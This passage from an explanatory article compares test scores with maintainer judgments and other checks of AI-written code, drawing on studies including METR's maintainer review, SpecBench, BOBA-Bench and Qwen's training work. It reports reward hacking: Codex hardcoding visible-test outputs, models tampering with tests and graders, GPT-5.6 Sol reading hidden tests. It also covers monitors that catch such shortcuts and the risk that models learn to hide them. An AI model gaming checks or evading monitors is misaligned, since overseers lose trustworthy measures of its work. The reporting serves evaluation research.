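+    if text.startswith("$"):                handles dollars only
+        text = text[1:]
+    if text == "":                          turns a missing price into 0
+        return 0.0
+    return float(text)
```

The patch passes, but a maintainer would have three objections. It duplicates logic from the project's existing `clean_number` function, which removes spaces and commas, so someone who later corrects one copy may forget the other. It removes only the dollar sign, so "£1,200" still causes a crash. Most seriously, it makes the import program offer products with missing prices for free. The old function stopped with an error on empty text, and the program used that error to identify those products.

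Anyone who has read the issue can spot the missing pound sign. A reviewer needs to know code outside the patch to notice the missing price or the duplicated logic, so a project's own maintainers make better reviewers than other programmers. Tests could catch the missing pound sign and price if somebody thought to write them, but no test of the program's output could catch the duplicated logic, because it doesn't affect the output.

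Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a real patch of this last kind. A C++ project called jsonschema wanted every warning to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the program's error output. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there. Under the project's merge criteria, this is a reason to block the patch, though a more lenient maintainer might merge it and tidy up afterwards.

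### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR used patches that five models had written in Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR recruited two active maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which apparently 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

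The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to one they could merge. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, although the maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

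METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. They rated the human patches about 90 percent of the way to a mergeable version on average, so many of the rejections were probably a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR divides each acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

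If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50 percent. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would reach 100 percent. Scores on the automatic tests need no adjustment, since all the human patches pass them.

The models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These differences imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and that maintainers accepted its patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about two in five of the patches that had passed, or nearly three in five after adjustment. The trade publication LeadDev reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which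 appears to be the unadjusted figure.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches. Maintainers accepted 68 percent of them, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 54 to 80 percent. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would be between about 15 and 29 points, so the main result holds. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because their own projects contain them. That would have raised the acceptance rate for human patches and made the models look worse by comparison.

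### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it failed to resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that passed the tests without resolving the issue is a false accept. Poor quality is different because the tests weren't written to detect it.

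Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to resolve the issue. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus's failures were due only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

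Someone who only wants a bug to disappear may not mind an unconventional patch. METR therefore tried a lower standard, counting every passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80 percent of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores, so patches that needed only small final fixes don't explain most of the gap.

The gap varied considerably between projects. In the last column, a plus sign means that test scores rose faster than acceptance rates.

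| Project | Maintainers | Average gap (points) | Change in gap per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | +21.4 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | +23.7 |
| All three | 4 | 24.2 | +9.6 |

Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest has stricter standards than other projects or its reviewer is stricter than most maintainers.

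The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The overall change of 9.6 points a year has a standard error of 5.5, and for scikit-learn the gap shrank. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the change fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

METR also converted the scores into a time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so these estimates involve some extrapolation and are less reliable than the difference in scores.

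The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to look for correct work that had been wrongly rejected. They would have merged a failed patch for only one issue, or 3.7 percent. METR did not choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. The figure is still low given how many overly strict tests OpenAI found, though such a test wrongly rejects a patch only when a model has written a correct one.

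### Limits of the study and newer models

Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standards. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers had no automatic tests or style checks, and they judged patches for old issues from one benchmark.

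METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because most projects want a fix to come with a test. In an earlier comparison of 18 larger tasks, METR (2025) had counted poor tests and documentation as faults.

The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the four researchers, who expects even a two- to tenfold gap to close quickly if AI capabilities keep doubling every three to six months. METR's measurements of working speed have already changed in that direction. In early 2025 it found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, but METR (2026) reports that later models probably speed developers up.

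Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer study with models from 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They set criteria in advance for patches they would merge, which programs and a language model then apply. Some criteria limit which files a patch may change. Another requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old code. A patch that violates any blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score based on the criteria they meet.

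In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on a revised version, according to LLM Reference. No patch can score more than 100 percent, so at least 54.6 percent of Opus 5.5's attempts met every blocking criterion. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the revised version gives zero to runs that looked up a solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

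These results suggest that newer models write mergeable patches more often. They are weaker evidence than METR's, because no maintainer read the individual patches. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check how well its grader agrees with the maintainers.

### Who reads the patches

Reviewing patches takes people time, and AI agents can increase the number of patches much faster than a project can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

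The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its AI label marked about 90 percent of pull requests.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

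Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The number with human comments therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers were still reading carefully, but they had not kept up with the growth in pull requests.

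The company's records show no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss defects that nobody has reported or fixed yet, and code that has become harder to maintain. The records would look the same if AI review had successfully replaced human review, if human reviewers had never caught much, or if the problems will appear only later. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

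AI-written changes can also take longer to review. At this company, they took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, but they did not go through more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

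Reviewers in open-source AI projects also pay less attention to code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that they now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The rate fell for pull requests with and without visible signs of AI use, so reviewers are not just skipping AI-written code.

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents from projects with more than 50 contributors estimate that nearly a third of incoming changes are low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The question groups low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, which can be good. Lucy Liu, a maintainer quoted in Information Age's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open-source code*, says that AI-written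 code has improved but that "the bottleneck is now review".

### What human and AI reviewers miss

Human reviewers also accept patches that don't do what their authors claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-examines 30 merged patches that coding agents claimed would make a program faster. Eighteen clearly improved the main measurement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Of 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown any improvement. Speed is hard to judge by reading code, but running the tests on the old code, as FrontierCode does, would have exposed the useless ones automatically.

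Reviewers can also overlook warnings that a tool would give them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5 percent of AI agents' attempts to reorganise existing code. Many of the merged changes added new Pylint warnings, though often while removing old ones. Some also added warnings from a security checker, which nobody visibly discussed.

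Language models can read every patch, and three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI tools to help vet submissions. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how well models review 219 pull requests. Its main measures are recall, the share of the known problems that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that match known problems. If a patch has five known problems and a model reports eight problems, four of which match, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 50 percent, so half of its reports may waste the maintainer's time.

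GitHub collected the known problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. A fault that none of these found does not lower anyone's recall, so recall can overstate how thorough reviewers are. A model may also lose precision for reporting a real problem that is missing from the collection. ReviewBench therefore also gives a version of each score in which an AI judge decides whether such extra findings are valid.

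In a trial with users of its own product, GitHub combined several independent reviews by a model into one. Recall rose by 13.6 percent and the cost of a review fell by 8 percent. These are relative changes, so they don't show how many faults the reviewer still missed. In the Bun translation, the reviewing agents caught the memory that Rust would have freed too early but missed the `debug_assert!` line.

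*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed more than a thousand developers and found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of having too much code to review. The survey can't establish whether AI review helps, because interviews suggested that developers with too much to review are more likely to turn to it.

### Code that passes tests but is harder to change

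A program can keep working while each change makes the next one harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents extend their own programs across 36 problems with 196 steps. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, and later three more languages. An agent that built Python's rules into every part of the tool must rewrite much of it. Hidden tests check only the tool's external behaviour, so each agent chooses its own design and has to work with that design in later steps.

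Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one, so the leap-year function, with two "if" lines, has a complexity of 3. Each function gets a weight:

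weight = complexity × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has eight small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4, and one main function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16. The small functions weigh 20 each, or 160 together, and the main function also weighs 160, so erosion is 50 percent. If the agent handles the next request by adding nine decisions and 44 lines to the main function, that function's weight rises to 300 and erosion rises to 65 percent. If it instead puts the nine decisions into three new functions of 16 lines each, erosion falls to 43 percent, and both versions could pass the same tests.

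Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. The model had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, and it repeated almost the same pair of branches for each of seven options. A maintainer would probably have asked for one shared function.

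Across all agents, the pass rate on tests of hidden functionality fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 percent between the start and end of the problems, so those tests showed little of the decline. But no agent passed every step of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8 percent of the steps. The average cost of a step more than doubled, possibly because the code had become harder to change. The later requests may also have been harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

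For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. The comparison is not entirely fair to the agents, because their only instruction was to solve the problem and nobody reviewed their code between steps.

Telling an agent to avoid verbose and overcomplicated code helped at first but usually did not stop the decline. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, so a benchmark that counted only tests would have ranked the messier programs higher.

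## Agents that work toward the tests they can see: SpecBench and BOBA-Bench

SlopCodeBench used its hidden tests only to grade the agents' programs. Developers also use tests in training, where the results determine which behaviour a model learns, and an agent at work can run the visible tests and revise its program until they pass. In both cases the tests select among programs, as they did in GenProg's search, and a program that passes without doing what was asked is kept just as a correct one would be.

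### From a test result to a reward

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) describes how it trains coding models on tasks like those in SWE-bench. The model attempts a task and receives a reward if the tests pass. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions in rewarded attempts and less likely to repeat those in the others.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two repair the bug properly, one passes by a shortcut and five fail. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. A common training method compares each reward with the group's average, which here is 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it, so training strengthens the shortcut as much as each proper repair. If one of the five failures was a correct repair that the tests wrongly rejected, training discourages it as much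 as the real failures.

A shortcut that passes tests more often than honest work can become a model's main method within a few rounds of training. Suppose honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 percent of the time. If each round trains the model to reproduce the mix of methods among its passing attempts, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows 2.25 times (0.9/0.4) per round. A shortcut that starts in 1 percent of attempts reaches 37 percent after five rounds and 97 percent after ten. In real training, honest attempts also get better, which slows this down. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure used for training or grading without doing the intended task. The example shows that reward hacking doesn't require any intention to cheat.

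Not every shortcut helped Qwen-Turbo, the model in the team's experiment. It passed the tests in 60 percent of its training attempts overall, but in only 47 percent of those where it tampered with tests and 41 percent of those where it tampered with the grading software. The team had already blocked some of the obvious shortcuts. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72 percent of those passed, so training would tend to reinforce this behavior.

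The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including its commands, edits and network access, and lowered the reward when it found a shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new kinds of shortcut to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two rows.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
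|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model scores almost 8 points lower on the tests, although it passed about 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. But the monitor that produced these counts also set the rewards. A model can avoid the monitor's penalties by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones the monitor doesn't detect, and either would lower the count of exploited successes. People would have to read a sample of the passing attempts to tell which had happened.

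The monitor doesn't address tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, so the team built a separate filter for them. The filter is an agent that explores the project, runs commands, reads the tests and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests check what it asks for. Some instructions referred to private chat discussions, and some tests required a spelling mistake in the output. When the team compared the filter with human judgments, about 76 percent of the tasks that its most accurate version approved were well matched, and it approved 87 percent of all well-matched tasks. Despite the filter's errors, training on filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and left those on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

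### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

An agent can also work toward the tests without any further training. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each for a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then check combinations of those features. The specification states that the program must handle such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets. The result is a difference between two pass rates:

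gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to write a database that understands SQL, a language for querying tables. The visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three, as in this query, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
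FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

Agents often wrote separate code for each SQL keyword, and these pieces did not share a record of the available columns. As a result, the code for `GROUP BY` could not find `departments.name`, which came from the join. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

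Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked each agent to improve its code. Nearly all the combinations came close to a perfect visible score, but Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower. Models that scored lower on a general knowledge test had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores. Companies have since released stronger models, whose gaps may be smaller.

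The gap was also larger for larger programs. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks with a reference program of under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some with over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (the abstract says 28). Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in this fit (R² = 0.21), and the largest programs include compilers and a kernel, which are difficult for reasons besides length.

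In the most extreme case, Codex responded to the C compiler task with a 2,900-line program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests instead of translating programs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program selected the version with stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests.

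Giving the agents more time did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of code for graphics processors, in which agents tried to make one component faster and the researchers then measured whether a whole training program sped up. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster component was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a faster program, and after 100 steps it was 58 points higher. On these tasks, asking the agent to check its own work for reward hacking whenever its score improved reduced reward hacking from 78.5 to 59.1 percent of runs. On a second set of tasks, reward hacking rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent after the same instruction.

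### What a gap can and cannot show

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking. The stored outputs clearly qualify, but the SQL databases are a less clear case, because a programmer who had never seen the visible tests might also have written a database whose parts don't fit together. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not hacking deliberately with the databases, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

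Some gap would appear even without such a design fault, because a program has more chances to fail a test that combines features. If a program handles each feature correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 95 percent of the single-feature tests but only about 81 percent (0.95⁴) of the tests that need four features, a gap of about 14 points.

If the agents were neglecting whatever the visible tests left out, adding visible tests of combined features should narrow the gap. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to implement, which suggests that the agents lacked ability rather than exploited the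 tests. A more direct experiment would be to give an agent the specification without any tests. If it then did better on the held-out tests, that would mean the visible tests had made its work worse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Carlini's agents had built, and it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. In nearly all its failures, the compiler accepted invalid C programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. Carlini's agents had never seen SpecBench, so they could not have exploited its visible tests. They had worked toward GCC's torture tests, which contain only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues see this as reward hacking too, but it is simpler to say that nobody had tested the compiler on invalid programs.

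Whatever its cause, the gap is still a useful warning that visible tests overstate how well a program works. The remedy depends on the cause, because a monitor like Qwen's can catch stored answers but not a badly designed database. The held-out score also matters, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. Codex's real compiler had a smaller gap than Carlini's, 10 points against 14.5, but passed only about half as many held-out tests.

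### Twenty requests in a row

Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no tests for a new feature except the ones it writes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026), examines what happens when the agent then builds more features. Their BOBA-Bench consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the code and its change history. Hidden tests check the current request and the earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result, and the next request follows even if tests fail. A chain counts as completed if the final program passes all the hidden tests.

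On average, ten models completed 95 percent of individual requests but only 51 percent of chains of requests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67 percent of chains, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39 percent.

The drop from 95 to 51 percent is less severe than it looks because a chain needs 20 successes. If each request had an independent 95 percent chance of success, 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of the chains would contain no mistakes, close to the observed 39 percent. The other completed chains contained a mistake that the agent later repaired. Cuadron and Gupta also found that the risk of a first mistake stayed roughly constant along the chain, at 3 to 6 percent per request. Agents therefore do about as well in a chain as on single requests until they make their first mistake, so the effect named in the title must arise after that point.

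Suppose the first request is for a leap-year function, and the agent leaves out the rule for years divisible by 400. Its own tests, for 1900, 2023 and 2024, all pass. The second request is for the number of days between two dates. The agent calls the existing function, so any period that includes 29 February 2000 comes out a day short. If the agent copies the expected value for its new test from the program's output, that test passes too. The third request is to save these day counts for another program. Correcting the leap-year function would then make new counts disagree with the saved ones, so the repair is now a larger job.

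Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect by letting agents continue after a mistake and counting how often they failed the next request's own tests, excluding old failures.

| Model | After verified work | After an undetected mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

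The first two columns overstate the effect of a mistake, because mistakes tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is likely to be difficult too. The last column corrects for this by using the same requests on correct code. On this comparison, a mistake raised the failure rate by 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 is small enough to be due to chance.

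Agents seldom fix their earlier mistakes. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27 percent ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Agents made a new mistake on 8.6 percent of requests, and on another 18 percent the only mistakes were left over from earlier requests.

In 44 percent of the chains that went wrong, the first mistake broke something that had worked before. One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. In response to an earlier request, GPT-5.6 Sol had added three markers that a programmer can write above a function. Each marker, used alone, turned the function into a command. The next request was to make the markers work together, but the model no longer had access to the earlier conversation. It checked the project's history, found that the markers had "only just" arrived, and concluded that there was no earlier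 behaviour to preserve. Its change stopped two of the markers from working alone, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

The tests for the new request all passed, so a benchmark that graded only that request would have accepted the change. But the mistake is partly open to interpretation, because the request didn't specify what a marker should do on its own. Only 12 of 24 graded attempts across the models passed. More generally, language models wrote BOBA-Bench's specifications from the hidden tests, and people have not yet reviewed them. When a judging model re-examined the doubtful failures, it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures (17 percent) to faults in the tests. Some of the undetected mistakes are therefore correct work that the tests wrongly rejected.

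BOBA-Bench also provides evidence on whether agents' code is harder to extend, a concern raised in SlopCodeBench. Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on human code and on agents' code, both of which passed all the earlier tests. The models' success rate was on average only 1 point lower on the agents' code. However, the comparison excludes projects in which a model never produced a correct starting point (40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model), and agents may have written their worst code in those.

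### What agents overlook and what an outside check adds

The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, but work that had just passed those tests still failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. The agents' own tests can still help, because an agent normally fixes the errors they reveal before it submits. The errors that remain are mostly in places it did not think to test.

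Asking another model to review the work hardly helped. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could run the code and write tests. They were right 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52 percent of those by other models.

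This was a hard test for a reviewer because the agents that wrote the wrong implementations had already missed the errors in them. Some implementations may have been counted as wrong when they were correct. If the tests were at fault for one in six of the implementations counted as wrong, a perfect reviewer would have scored about 92 percent, still far above 53 percent.

Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agent one chance to repair its work whenever a request failed the hidden tests, telling it only that verification had failed. The average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. Gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points, and three of the ten were too small to rule out chance.

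Agents failed the next request about as rarely after a successful repair as after verified work. Fable 5 failed it 5.7 percent of the time after a successful repair and 22.7 percent of the time after an unsuccessful one. Part of this difference may be because the mistakes agents could repair were in easier parts of the project. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code, without the message, did not help, so the improvement seems to come from the message itself.

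Agents benefited more from detailed feedback than from extra attempts. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of repair with a message that didn't name them. After eight rounds with that message, more than 40 percent of the mistakes made by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 remained. The share of chains in which an agent broke a test that had been passing also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

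In these experiments the message came from hidden tests, which a real user doesn't have. A user who tries out each feature will sometimes report a problem when nothing is wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms to two models. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the gain.

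### Three time horizons for one model

Shortcuts also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or hidden source code.

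An evaluator can count an attempt that passes by cheating as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, passes five by cheating and fails two. The table shows its success rate under each rule, next to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating counts as | Success rate in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95 percent interval |
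|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (attempt discarded) | 3 of 5 (60%) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this gives the model a result of 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, but credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

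METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR also thinks training such behaviour away could be dangerous. If later models show much less of it, they may have stopped cheating or learned to hide it from monitoring. The same doubt applies to the Qwen team's figure of 0.56 percent.

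### Whether checking has become harder than writing

The Qwen team argues that checking a coding agent's solution is becoming harder than producing one. Models can now write complex programs easily, but every automatic check only approximates what the user wants. Training a model against such a check pushes it toward solutions that pass the check without doing what the user wants.

The team judges a check by three properties: whether it is practical to run on every attempt in training (scalability), how much of the user's intention it captures (faithfulness), and whether its verdicts stay reliable for unusual programs and when a model is learning to satisfy it (robustness). Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but capture only a small part of the user's intention. Language models used as judges are scalable and can consider more of what the user wants, but a model in training can learn to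 exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are far too few of them to review millions of attempts.

The team found one of these weaknesses in its experiments with web pages. When the reward came from a model that looked at the source code and screenshots, the model in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. Code length stayed stable when a program instead clicked through the page in a browser and a model judged what happened. The team concludes that developers must keep improving their checks as the models improve.

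The paper's evidence supports that advice better than it supports the broader claim, because the team doesn't compare the effort of writing programs with the effort of checking them. The paper cites Rice's theorem, but that result dates from 1953 and applies to all programs, so it can't be the reason for a recent change. Writing code now takes much less human effort, so the human work of checking it looks large by comparison.

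Running finished tests still costs far less than having a model write the program, as it did for SWE-bench. The Qwen team's claim therefore fits requests where nobody has yet worked out what the tests should require better than jobs like translating Bun, which already had many good tests.

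## A proof in place of tests: the CompCert compiler

A program can pass every visible test by storing the answers, but a proof can cover every possible input. The programmer states the requirement as a formal specification, a set of conditions precise enough for a machine to process. The proof shows that the program always meets these conditions, and a second program checks every step of the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because somebody finds a separate proof for each program.

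Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by storing the first number and replacing it whenever it reads a bigger one. After the first number, the stored number is the largest read so far. If that is true before the program reads another number, it is still true afterwards, whether or not the new number is bigger. So it is true at the end of a list of any length. A condition that stays true on every pass through a loop is called an invariant, and it lets a few lines of reasoning replace an unlimited number of tests.

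### Specifying a sort

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that each function meets its specification. This is a first attempt at specifying a function that sorts whole numbers:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It requires that, for any two positions in the output, the number at the earlier position is no larger than the one at the later position. The last lines are the program, which ignores its input and returns an empty list. It meets the specification, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input:

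```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. For the input 3, 1, 3, the two conditions give these results:

| Output | In order? | Same numbers, equally often? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

Together, the conditions allow exactly one output for each input. The verifier usually needs hints from the programmer, such as loop invariants, to prove that a real sorting program meets the conditions. Without these hints, it may fail to find a proof and reject a correct program.

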